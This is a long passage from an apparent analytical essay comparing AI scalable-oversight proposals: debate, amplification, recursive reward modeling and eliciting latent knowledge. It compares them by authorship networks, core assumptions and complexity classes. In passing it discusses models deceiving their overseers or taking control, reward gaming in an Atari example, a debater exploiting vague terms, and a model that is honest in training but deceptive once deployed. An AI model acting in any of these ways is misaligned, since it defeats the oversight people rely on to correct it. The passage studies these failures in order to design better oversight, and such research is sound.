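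In a network linking authors who had written together, 83.1% of the links joined people with the same label. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The communities are clearly somewhat separate, but less so than the 83.1% suggests. The network includes only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had written on both sides.

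Roytburg and Miller measured joint authorship because they considered citations a noisier sign of collaboration. They also say that they measured social and institutional separation, which doesn't rule out an exchange of ideas. A 2026 paper discussed below misdescribes their result as "citation homophily", a tendency to cite one's own group.

We can't tell from the study whether debate and amplification differ, because it wasn't designed to find divisions within safety research. A more fine-grained study might not help either if researchers sorted papers by keyword, because they would group unrelated work that shares a name and separate related work that goes by different names.

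Research communities can work on much the same thing while ignoring each other. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to check 3,555 safety and ethics papers for references to the other field, and found none in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. Yet the two fields' methods overlapped, perhaps most strikingly in learning human values and preferences, including with reward models. One author assigned these topics from titles and abstracts, and the overlap shows that the fields have common ground, but not that their ideas are the same.

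Close contact between researchers is no better as evidence that their ideas are the same. Leike and colleagues thank Christiano, Irving and Amodei for detailed feedback on the recursive reward modeling paper. A map of who helped whom in 2018 would therefore group all the main proposals together, even if they had nothing in common except their reviewers. Researchers with a new idea often show it to the people whose own work makes them most likely to see how it differs from theirs.

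Grouping papers by subject can separate work that belongs together. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports a survey that found five clusters in the alignment literature. It lists reward learning under systems that act in an environment, and scalable oversight under systems that classify, predict or generate text. Recursive reward modeling belongs under both reward learning and scalable oversight.

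### Different aims under "AI alignment"

Two teams can also use the word "alignment" for different goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three: that a system reliably does what its developers want, that it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, and that a very capable system doesn't pursue its own goals against human interests, up to and including taking control.

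Jha and colleagues argue that these aims compete. Making a model less prone to invent facts should reduce misinformation, for example, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, perhaps even at deceiving its overseers. They conclude that no single ideal can unify aims when progress on one sets back another. This seems too strong. Low price and safety often compete in car design, but buyers still have a single idea of a good car that gives weight to both. The paper's examples are also hypothetical, and it leaves to future research whether inventing fewer facts makes a model better at scheming.

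The weaker point still holds, and it matters for comparing proposals. Suppose debate makes a model's reports on long proofs more accurate. A team that wants reliable reports would count that as a success. A team that fears deception would want to know what happens when the model has a reason to mislead the judge, and average accuracy might not tell them. The two teams could accept every result and still disagree completely about whether debate "works for alignment". As Jha and colleagues point out, no network study could reveal this, because a network shows who works together and not whether their aims conflict.

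### A checklist for names

- Describe each proposal in two sentences without using its name. Say who judges, what the judge sees and what the model is trained to do. If this can't be done, the name probably refers to a framework or a problem.
- Look for the definition in the paper at hand, not in the older paper it cites, and note the year.
- When somebody says that one proposal is an instance of another, ask for a method that would not be an instance. If they struggle to name one, the statement carries little information.
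- When a familiar idea appears under a new name, find out why someone changed it and whether any method joined or left the group as a result.
- Keep the question of who thought of it first separate from the question of whether it is the same idea.
- Use shared authors, acknowledgements and citations to decide what to read next. Don't count them for or against a difference.
- Write down which aim each team has in mind and what result would satisfy it.
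- If the two descriptions match, treat the proposals as one until somebody points to a difference. If they don't match, the difference may still be superficial, and it is time to ask what each team would refuse to give up.

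## Second comparison: find the commitments each proposal will not give up

Researchers seldom announce which assumptions they would keep after a bad result, so anyone who wants to know a proposal's hard core has to work it out. This takes four steps:

1. Write the proposal as a claim that could turn out to be false.
2. List what must be true for the claim to hold, including anything the founding paper leaves unsaid.
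3. Imagine a disappointing experiment, and ask which of these assumptions the proposal's supporters would blame last.
4. Compare that guess with what they blamed when real results disappointed them.

The founding paper is usually enough for steps 1 to 3, but step 4 needs later work.

### Turning a proposal into a claim

A scheme that a researcher posted on an alignment forum in 2021 helps with step 1. It treats alignment as the job of making AIs well-behaved, and asks anyone with a solution to say which AIs they mean and what they count as well-behaved. Every solution assumes at least a partial answer to both questions, often without stating it. Filling in the blanks gives these claims:

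- **Reward modeling.** The AIs are agents that act in some environment, and a well-behaved agent does what its user intends. The claim is that an agent will do so if it learns to score well with a reward model trained on the user's feedback. Leike and colleagues consider only one agent with one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences should count.
- **Amplification.** The AIs are models that answer questions, and a well-behaved model answers as a person would with the help of an enormous team of copies of themselves. The claim is that repeatedly training a model to imitate a person assisted by copies of the model will approximate this.
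- **Debate.** The AIs again answer questions, and a well-behaved one gives true and useful answers. The claim is that two equally strong debaters who train to win before a human judge will learn to do this, even on matters far beyond the judge's own ability.

Amplification and debate have different criteria for success. Suppose the gap on page 140 of the long proof is so subtle that it would fool even a huge team of copies of our mathematician. A model that accepts the proof still meets amplification's criterion, because the team would have accepted it too. But debaters who don't point out the gap fail to meet debate's criterion.

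### What each team would blame last

Step 2 is easy for reward modeling, because Leike and colleagues number their assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning handles other fuzzy concepts well, such as the difference between cats and dogs. They also argue that if any behaviour avoids all the problems they worry about, then some reward function rewards exactly that behaviour. This shows that there is something correct to learn but, as they acknowledge, not that a model can learn it from a realistic amount of feedback.

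Leike and colleagues are also fairly open about what they would blame if the approach failed. Machine learning models are easy to fool with specially crafted inputs and often do badly in unfamiliar situations, but they call such problems "relevant but not contradictory" to the assumption. They say a better reward model could in principle stop agents from gaming the reward, although such gaming may be the approach's greatest weakness in practice. In the Atari example, where the predicted score rose as the real one collapsed, the researchers had frozen the reward model before training a new agent against it. Leike and colleagues recommend updating the reward model while the agent learns. They list ten such remedies for five expected difficulties, and none involves giving up the idea that a model can learn what people intend.

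Their second assumption is that evaluating is often easier than doing. Plain reward modeling could still be useful for tasks where this is false, but recursive reward modeling depends on it. In one of the paper's examples, a developer trains an agent to write a fantasy novel. Helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, so that the user doesn't have to read the whole book unaided. This works only if each helper's job is simpler than writing the novel, because otherwise the developer would have no easier task to start with.

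Christiano and colleagues state one key assumption behind amplification, that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than a single copy. The copies don't have to work together efficiently, since the model still has something to learn from if ten of them do only 10% better than one. They argue that human organisations already outperform individuals at many tasks, and that coordinating copies should be easier than managing a human team because the copies can work one after another and have no office politics.

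That assumption is about performance, and a team can be more capable than any of its members without being more trustworthy. Amplification also needs each small step to be trustworthy, and it needs training to preserve that trustworthiness when a single model learns to imitate the team. Christiano and colleagues say less about this, though they note that training discards the team's structure and that the model may solve the task in a completely different way. They count this flexibility as an advantage because working through separate pieces can be very inefficient, but it is also the most obvious way trustworthiness could be lost. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version with a safeguard against this, in which a person inspects the model at intervals during training, with the model's help.

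In his 2018 forum exchange with Leike, Christiano wrote that the human wasn't an essential part of amplification, and that the process might well start from some simple kind of reasoning that accepts correction. So he seemed more willing to replace the human than to give up the cycle of assembling a more capable team and training a model on its output.

Debate's central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This claim is easy to find but easy to misstate. Leike and colleagues describe it as the assumption that telling the truth is easier for an agent than lying, which is a different claim. Suppose it takes a debater great effort to explain a true answer convincingly, less effort to invent a false one, and almost none to expose the false one. Then lying is easier than telling the truth but still harder than refuting a lie. For step 2, it is safer to copy the original wording.

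Irving and colleagues hope that three further claims will follow from the central one. The first is that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing strategy, both will try to tell the truth. The second is that training will get close to such an equilibrium. The third is that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures.

The paper also has a long section on reasons to worry, which is useful for step 3. If people are poor judges, it suggests taking a majority vote, finding people who judge better, changing their instructions, training them, or using debate only for questions they judge well. All of these change the judging and leave the central claim intact. The paper also considers rewarding both debaters for honesty. It rejects this because the method relies on each debater looking for flaws in the other's arguments, so the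 contest between them seems to be part of the core.

Debate has the longest record to check in step 4, and new theory was still appearing in September 2026, in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) replaced this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Under their rules, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows much more slowly, even if the dishonest debater gets exponentially many. In experimental work, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped the requirement that judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. Both papers kept the contest between debaters and the hope that the honest one would win.

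These readings give the following cores:

| Proposal | What supporters would keep | What they would change first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modeling | A model can learn people's intentions from their feedback | The kind and amount of feedback; when to update the reward model | Good: Leike and colleagues state the assumption and defend it against known weaknesses |
| Recursive reward modeling | The same, and evaluating with help is easier than doing | How to divide up the evaluation; how to train the helpers | Fair: the recursion in Leike and colleagues depends on it, but this comes only from the founding paper |
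| Amplification | Hard thinking divides into small, trustworthy steps, and training on the result keeps it trustworthy | The human; whether the model learns by imitation or from a reward | Mixed: Christiano and colleagues state that coordinated copies beat one copy, but the part about trust is mostly inference |
| Debate | It is harder to lie than to refute a lie | The judges and their instructions; the honest side's computing power | Best: Irving and colleagues call it their central claim, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed other assumptions around it |

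### How finely to describe a core

Anyone who thinks the proposals are one idea can object that the table's wording creates the differences. Irving and colleagues themselves describe debate and amplification in nearly matching terms. Debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie, and basic amplification, when a person writes the questions, assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debate also resembles methods in which a person splits up a hard task, because both end with something a person can manage.

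A still coarser description covers everything in the table: AI help can extend human judgement, and developers can train models on the improved judgement. Leike describes the field in roughly this way. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he explains that AI progress doesn't raise the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, so he expects ordinary human feedback to start failing at some point. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he describes scalable oversight as training AIs to help us supervise, and says there are various ideas for how to do it. The forum entry *Scalable Oversight*, last edited in April 2026, likewise calls debate and amplification "variants".

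This description is informative because it excludes some things. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Ansh distinguishes scalable oversight from weak-to-strong generalization, in which a developer trains a strong model on a weak supervisor's flawed judgements and hopes the model will outperform the supervisor. Researchers have tried this by training GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. The method doesn't share the coarse core because it doesn't improve the supervisor's judgements.

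But if a coarse enough description always gives one core and a fine enough one always gives several, it seems anyone can get the answer they want. One solution is to **choose the coarsest description that a single result could still refute**. The result has to come from a fair test, one where supporters agreed beforehand that the judge, the models and the training were good enough. Otherwise they could always blame something else, as Lakatos's astronomer did.

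Suppose researchers collect long proofs with known flaws and recruit a judge whom the debate team accepts as competent. They train two evenly matched debaters for as long as the team asks. If the debater who defends the flawed proof still usually wins, then the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is false, at least for proofs. This result wouldn't refute the broader claim that AI help can extend human judgement, because amplification might still work. It would refute a narrower claim about six-turn debates with one judge, but the team would probably just try ten turns or three judges. The claim about lying is at the right level of generality, because without it the team would no longer have the same reason to expect debate to work.

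The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has already sorted proposals in a similar way, after running a prize for ideas about how to get a model to report what it knows. ARC's *ELK prize results* grouped about 90% of the submissions by the counterexample that defeats them. The submissions converged more than the organisers had expected. Eighteen people, most of them listed separately, had proposed some version of training the model's reports to be useful to a second AI. Counting titles would have made these look like many ideas, even though one objection applied to all of them. However, ARC's counterexamples were imagined, and it is much easier to agree on what would defeat a proposal in an imagined case than in an experiment.

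### Does debate belong with "recursive oversight"?

In one online discussion, a researcher preferred the term "recursive oversight" for methods that use weaker AIs to help oversee stronger ones. Another participant asked whether the term also covered debate and recursive reward modeling, where the helpers can be as strong as the model they help to oversee. The researcher then suggested redefining it as techniques that try to bootstrap from weak oversight to stronger oversight. This definition covers amplification and recursive reward modeling but apparently not debate, and the researcher was fine with leaving debate out.

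Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* uses the same term and almost the same definition, but includes debate in the group. A developer starts with an imperfect reward signal R, uses AI assistants to build a better signal R′, and ideally repeats the process to get R″ and so on.

The rule helps to settle who is right. If a fair test showed that errors grow with each round, whatever the developers do to limit them, it would rule out bootstrapping, and with it amplification and recursive reward modeling, because each round relies on models from earlier rounds. Basic debate could survive that result because, although the debaters get stronger by playing against each other, the standard they have to meet is still one person's verdict, or a prediction of it. So the forum definition reflects a real difference, but Anthropic's grouping makes sense for more elaborate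 versions of debate, in which models trained through one set of debates help the judge with the next.

Amplification and recursive reward modeling both depend on bootstrapping, but recursive reward modeling also depends on evaluation with help being easier than doing the task, while amplification depends on people being able to divide up their thinking. Leike and colleagues point out that users of their method need to evaluate only outcomes, whereas amplification tries to capture how an expert reasons. The two are therefore distinct proposals that share one commitment and differ on another, which is the kind of partial overlap Laudan had in mind.

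### Do they all assume that models want reward?

Another forum dispute began when someone listed debate among the techniques that assume the AI is motivated by its training signal, meaning that it wants the reward itself. An AI might also score just as well in training while wanting something else.

One participant denied that debate needs this assumption, because debate could simply be a way to train a model too capable for ordinary human feedback. Another replied that debate does model agents as optimised to increase their reward, and is meant to give them a reward that is harder to hack. This participant thought that once agents are capable enough, being optimised for reward differs little from being motivated by it, because strong agents will learn to seek reward in new situations. A third imagined using debate while assuming the worst about the AI's motives and relying on other measures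 to stop it from causing a catastrophe.

The founding papers support a mixed answer. Leike and colleagues come very close to the disputed assumption when they say that if we understand an agent's reward function, we know whether its intentions match the user's. They also warn of a "reward-result gap", where an agent may seem to pursue something other than the reward it received. But the causes they list are mostly faults in training, such as too little exploration, and an agent that scored well for ulterior reasons might show no gap until after training. Irving and colleagues assume, at least in their theory, that each debater maximises its chance of winning. In basic amplification, the model learns by imitation, so it has no reward to pursue.

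Not every proposal, therefore, assumes that the model is motivated by reward. They all assume, more broadly, that a model's behaviour in training is a good guide to what it will do later. Suppose a fair test finds a model that argues honestly through months of training and then deceives people once it is in use. This would be a serious problem for anyone relying on debate alone, but it wouldn't show that lying is easier than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues expected developers to need other methods alongside debate, and the third participant's suggestion would keep debate while dropping the assumption about motives.

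All three proposals thus share the assumption, though it is not the core of any of them. A funder who backs all three should still worry about it.

### A proposal with a different core

ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* should give a different result under the same procedure. It starts with a model that predicts the future and may show people an outcome that looks good but is bad. The model may have information that the outcome is bad, so the problem is how to train it to report it. The core assumption is roughly that the model already has this knowledge and that training can get it to report it honestly, even when nobody can check the report. Under the heading "Honesty", Anthropic describes a similar hope that honest answers might share some recognisable structure, which would let developers identify them without knowing whether they are accurate.

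In 2026 Anthropic published work on probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. One method gives the model a statement and its opposite, then adjusts the probe until it gives them confident and opposite scores, without needing labels for which statement is true. Another method trains the probe on easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the probe will also work on hard ones. Neither relies on making a judge better at evaluating the hard questions.

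The rule clearly separates this approach from debate. If liars kept winning fair debates, probes could still work as well as before. If models turned out to have no consistent internal sign of what they believe, probes would be unlikely to work, but a debate opponent could still find the gap on page 140.

The coarse description also fits one suggested use of honest reports, which is to tell human raters what an AI's planned actions would lead to so that they can give better feedback for training it. The AI's help extends human judgement, and the developer then turns that judgement into reward. Because the description fits even the case chosen as a contrast, it is too coarse for deciding whether debate and amplification are distinct.

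### Similar beliefs, different work

Comparing core commitments can also make two agendas look more alike than they are. One researcher compared four approaches to inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the goal its developers trained it for, and looked for beliefs that divided them. The questions included how precise a theory of rational agents can be and whether something that behaves like an agent must also have an agent's internal structure.

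Proponents of two of the approaches thought theory could clear up some confusion but not do much more. On the question about structure, one group had a position and the other's view was unclear. Yet their daily work is very different. One group runs experiments on models that behave well in training and pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. The other uses Christiano's method. They imagine a story where the best existing technique leads to disaster, strip it down to the essentials, design an algorithm that prevents it, and then look for a new story. The researcher who compared the approaches concluded that Christiano's method was the main thing that set his approach apart. The comparison was early and exploratory, so it might have missed a belief that matters.

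After the four steps, it is therefore worth asking what each team would do next if nothing went wrong. Lakatos called this kind of plan the positive heuristic, and it differs considerably across the 2018 papers. Christiano and colleagues wanted to move from toy problems to real tasks that people would have to divide up themselves. Leike and colleagues suggested using existing games, hiding the score from the agent and using it to generate artificial feedback. Irving and colleagues wanted experiments on human judges, and built a website for one in which two people see a photo of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel to a judge who can't see the photo. In informal games, the team found that lying was extremely difficult for skilled players.

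Two teams with the same core commitments but different plans still offer a funder some variety, because one plan may fail for practical reasons while the other succeeds.

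## Third comparison: translate one proposal into another

Teams that would protect different assumptions might still be building equivalent schemes. If someone could turn any debate into an amplification and back with little loss, it would matter less that one team talks about lies and the other about small steps. Irving and colleagues made a start on this in 2018 using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that must finish in a reasonable time, assumed perfect training, and asked which problems the scheme could then solve.

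This test doesn't require guessing what researchers would blame for a bad result. But it compares idealised versions of the proposals, which can leave out differences between the real ones.

### Five classes of problem

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with n, the length of the input. They consider polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, manageable and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, impractical for long inputs. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is a number with 31 digits.

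| Class | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time to find the answer | Is this list in alphabetical order? |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a "yes", given a suitable hint | Is there a round trip on this map that visits every town exactly once? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in Go with a limited number of turns? |
| EXP | Exponential time to find the answer | Will this program stop within 2ⁿ steps? |
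| NEXP | Exponential time to check a "yes", given a hint that may be exponentially long | Does this enormous logic puzzle, which a short program describes, have a solution? |

Each class contains all the ones above it, and most researchers believe each is strictly larger than the last. The idealised judge can solve exactly the problems in P, while the models have unlimited computing power.

### One formula in three schemes

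Suppose x and y can each be true or false. The claim "there is an x such that for every y, (x or y) and (x or not y)" is correct, because x = true satisfies both brackets whatever y is. This claim is easy to check by hand, but deciding whether such claims are true when they alternate "there is" and "for every" over many variables is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

In **debate**, Alice defends the claim and Bob attacks it. Alice proposes x = true, and Bob objects with y = false. The judge substitutes both values, finds that both brackets are true, and names Alice the winner. Alice would also have won if Bob had chosen y = true. If Alice had proposed x = false, either value of y would have made one of the brackets false.

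Bob's role is clearer when the claim is false. If we change the second bracket to (not x or not y), the formula holds only when x and y differ, so Bob can always win by copying Alice's value. But if he picks y at random, he loses half the time, and the judge accepts a false claim. The mathematical results assume that Bob never makes this sort of mistake.

In **amplification**, the judge asks copies of the model whether the original formula holds for every y if x is true, and whether it does if x is false. He answers yes if at least one copy does. To settle either question, someone in the judge's position asks further copies about y = true and y = false, and answers yes only if both copies do. This leaves four questions with no unknowns. For x = true both answers are yes, and for x = false both are no, so the final answer is yes. The model learns to answer the four simplest questions first,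 then the two about x, then the whole claim. The judge's "at least one" rule replaces Alice's proposal, and the "both" rule at the next step replaces Bob's objection.

In **recursive reward modeling**, the developer first trains a helper, A₁, to find counterexamples. Given a value of x, A₁ suggests a y, and the judge rewards A₁ if that y makes the formula false. The developer then trains A₂ to propose x, and the judge rewards A₂ if the formula is true with A₁'s y, so A₂ learns to propose x = true.

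Leike and colleagues pointed out this correspondence in 2018. When a forum reader couldn't see where the "for every" came from, Leike explained that the helper might look for the biggest weakness in a plan, and said this resembled debate. The correspondence depends on giving the helper that job, because a helper that summarises a novel's plot or checks its grammar isn't searching for a decisive objection.

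### From NP to PSPACE

A model that copies the judge's answers can solve only problems in P. If the model proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the scheme reaches NP. Leike and colleagues place plain reward modeling here. Allowing one objection to the answer extends the scheme to problems such as the formula above, and each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that debate reaches PSPACE if the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

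One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. Under the rules, she has to give a count for each half of the range. She might say 95 up to 500, which is correct, and 74 above it, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split that in turn. After about ten splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge has only had to add some small numbers and check whether that one is prime. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so the method still works for ranges that nobody could count through.

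Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. Each debate has polynomial length, so a computer could search all possible debates one at a time, reusing the same memory, to find out who wins with optimal play.

The same limit causes trouble in practice, according to Barnes and Christiano's *Writeup* (2020). If an argument depends on something too long to fit in the transcript, the debaters can only describe it loosely, and a dishonest debater can exploit the vagueness. In a practice debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, one debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and water would spill out of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the combined displacement of the ice and air doesn't. The debater switched between these two meanings of "the iceberg's displacement" depending on which step was under attack.

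Their remedy is cross-examination. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which has no information about which step will be attacked and so can't tailor its answer. In the idealised model, this commits the opponent to an exponentially long calculation, of which the judge needs to see only a few bits, and debate then reaches NEXP. One extra rule therefore moved debate to a different complexity class, although its researchers would be unlikely to say they had started a new programme.

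For amplification, Irving and colleagues gave a short argument instead of a proof. PSPACE can be defined as the class of problems that two players can settle in a contest of polynomial length, or as the class that recursion of polynomial depth can settle. Debate fits the first definition and amplification fits the second, so they expected the two to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

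### A list and its revision

In July 2020, Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extended this test to other proposals. Under its definition, a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, a polynomial-time judge can behave during training in a way that makes any model trained to the optimum answer correctly. Hubinger revised several entries before the end of the month.

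| Scheme | First list | Revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an unaided person | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification, by imitation or by approval | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modeling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making (one model predicts the judge's opinion, another tries to shift the prediction) | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers to text of any length | R, everything a computer can decide given unlimited time | R |

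Hubinger credited Leike and colleagues with proving only that recursive reward modeling reaches NP. This slightly understates their work, because they compared plain reward modeling with NP and had already suggested that each level of recursion adds another quantifier ("there is" or "for every").

His own proof for recursive reward modeling is a translation. Write M(q) for the model's answer to a question q, and H(q, M) for the answer a person gives with the model's help. Amplification by imitation trains the model until M(q) = H(q, M). In approval-based amplification, the person scores the model's answer instead of giving it one to copy. Hubinger has the person work out H(q, M) anyway, and then award the score

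−d(M(q), H(q, M)),

where d is the distance between the two answers. The best possible score is 0, and the model gets it only by giving the answer it would otherwise have learned to imitate.

The same method works for recursive reward modeling. The question is the situation, the answer is the action, the task ends after one step, and the agent is its own assistant. If the person scores by distance as before, the agent learns the same answers amplification would have taught it. With the formula above, the person works out "yes" with help, so an agent that answers "yes" scores 0 and one that answers "no" scores −1.

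The proof is sound, but it requires the judge to produce the right answer before he can evaluate the agent's. The helper and the agent are also the same model with the same job. Recursive reward modeling can therefore imitate amplification, but only by giving up the assumption that set it apart, which is that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one. Hubinger didn't prove the converse, that amplification can do everything recursive reward modeling can.

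The revision came from asking smaller questions. In the original proof for amplification, each question contains the whole memory of a computer partway through a calculation. The person carries out one step and asks the model about the result. Because the person has to read the question, the memory can only be of polynomial size. In the revised proof, each question is about what a single memory cell contains at a single step. The answer depends only on a few facts about the step before, such as what that cell and its neighbours contained. Writing down a step number as large as 2ⁿ takes only about n binary digits, so the questions stay short even when the calculation is exponentially long. If the model is right about the start, the person can be right about the next step, and so on to the end. A commenter had sketched the same argument under the original list, and Hubinger replied that he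 was already preparing a version.

The gap in power between amplification and debate comes from the different limits the analyst sets on each. The revised proof for amplification lets an answer depend on a chain of exponentially many earlier answers, while a debate may have only polynomially many moves. Irving and colleagues had assumed polynomial depth for amplification too, and with that limit it drops back to PSPACE.

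### What a place in the list means

Two entries in the table are exact. Perfectly imitating a polynomial-time judge can't solve problems outside P, and debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE. Irving has also described cross-examination as equal to NEXP. Hubinger warned that his own entries were only lower bounds, so a scheme might solve harder problems than he had shown. The revision confirmed this almost immediately. Two schemes in different rows may therefore belong together, and a better proof for one of them isn't enough to show that they are distinct.

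Schemes in the same class can also work very differently. Suppose a judge can compare any two holiday destinations and wants the best of a thousand. In debate, Alice names one and Bob names a better one if he can, so two moves are enough. Amplification has to compare destinations in pairs, then keep pairing the winners for about ten rounds. Both schemes find the best destination, but Irving and colleagues concluded that shallow debate is more powerful than shallow amplification. Real systems will probably be shallow, so this difference could matter more than whether two schemes share a class.

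Ideas other than debate also correspond to PSPACE. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier back to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, a theoretical model of computation. Debate is not the same idea as that model, which is decades older than the alignment field, so two proposals can belong to the same complexity class and still be distinct.

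Another objection concerns the assumption of optimal play. A commenter on Hubinger's list argued roughly as follows:

- Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
- At their optimum, debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling would solve such problems.
- So nobody can build a machine that reaches the optimum.
- The arguments that these schemes are safe are about the optimum.
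- So those arguments don't show that any system people could actually build would be safe.

One reply was that P only stands in for what a person can solve. People can settle an NP-complete logic puzzle if it has fewer than ten clauses, and they can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. On this reading, the first premise becomes the claim that no machine can solve problems people can't, which is much less plausible. Another reply was that results about the optimum are still useful, just as a proof that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions gives an engineer more confidence in it. Hubinger accepted that arguments about the optimum don't necessarily apply to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad for the schemes, but he thought they would need guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

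The objection shows that a proposal's place in the list is not evidence that it is safe. Irving and colleagues themselves said that no practical system can play optimally, and that their hope for nearly optimal play was "far from a solid argument". The objection weakens the comparison less, because the formula alternates between proposal and objection in the same way whether or not anyone can play perfectly. But two schemes that are equivalent only under optimal play, which neither can achieve, could still behave quite differently in practice.

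Irving and colleagues give an example of a gap between theory and practice. Splitting a calculation in half, as with the primes, also lets the judge check a long simulation. But if each step involves chance, Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but very unlikely together. Fixing the random choices beforehand keeps the problem in PSPACE, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real agents could learn to play the resulting game.

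### Judges nobody can look inside

The algorithm that stands in for the judge also differs from a person in that anyone can read its code. In 2025 Irving argued that this difference matters a great deal. A developer can question a person but can't inspect the rules by which the person answers. Complexity theorists call something that can be questioned but not inspected an oracle, and they say a result relativises if it still holds when everyone involved can consult one. Irving's rule of thumb is that a proof about supervision has to relativise to be relevant to safety.

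The rule separates debate from another scheme with the same power. A famous theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE. Debate's second model would then seem unnecessary. But the proof turns logic into arithmetic. It replaces "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), where 1 means true and 0 means false, and then tests the result at random numbers. The formula from earlier becomes

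(1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)) × (1 − (1 − x)y).

This equals 1 when x is 1, but it also has a value for inputs other than 0 and 1. When x is 3 and y is 2, it equals −5. (The real proof uses a finite number system.) A person's judgment has no such values. Our mathematician can say whether an argument convinces him, but not how convincing it would be if its first premise had a truth value of 3. The theorem fails with a randomly chosen oracle. Debate's proof still works, because the players only choose true or false for each variable and consult the judge once at the end.

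Irving allowed that somebody might find a useful exception, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presented one a year later. Its single-prover schemes can consult human judgement, provided that either the final result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong, or the judgements follow a simple kind of polynomial. The second condition seems hard for a developer to establish. The first is more realistic, for example when a conclusion depends on a large majority of many separate judgements. Competition between models is therefore not the only way to cope with a black-box judge.

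Li and colleagues found a limit that should apply well beyond debate. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says only 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under their rules, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile, so she has to offer a sturdier one.

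When the papers depend on further claims in the same way, each level multiplies the expected number of attempts Bob needs by about four. Three levels take about 64 attempts, compared with 970,299 claims in the full tree. Li and colleagues proved that no scheme can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, so further progress would require knowing something about how people judge. Calling a debate an amplification would presumably not get around this limit, because amplification relies on human judgements in the same way.

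A later debate protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee holds for each individual question instead of on average over many. Comparing schemes by the class of problems they can solve would miss this difference, even between two versions of debate.

### How much the judge has to read

A finer measure is the number of bits of a debate that the judge must read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call this debate query complexity in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They proved that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus some fixed advice for each question length.

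In the proof, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have used to reach a verdict. If she cheats, Bob points to a step that doesn't follow. For a calculation with m steps, the judge reads log₂ m bits to learn which step Bob chose, then 3 more for that step's result and its two inputs. For a million steps, the judge would read about 23 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, is too optimistic as a general one. Their formula gives about 43 if the judge's own calculation takes a trillion steps, which is still remarkably few. A bigger difficulty is that everyone has to know the judge's calculation step by step, and nobody knows that for a human judge. The paper lists this as an open problem, along with what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

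They also call this technique cross-examination, which is another case of one name covering two techniques. In Barnes and Christiano's version, a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent, which extends the problems debate can solve to NEXP. In this version, a debater points to one bad step, which saves the judge a lot of reading but doesn't extend debate beyond PSPACE/poly.

Query complexity could be a more useful way to compare proposals than complexity classes, because it reflects how much of its judges' time a lab would have to pay for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked it out only for debate, so someone would first have to do the same for amplification and recursive reward modeling.

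### Whether a model can learn it

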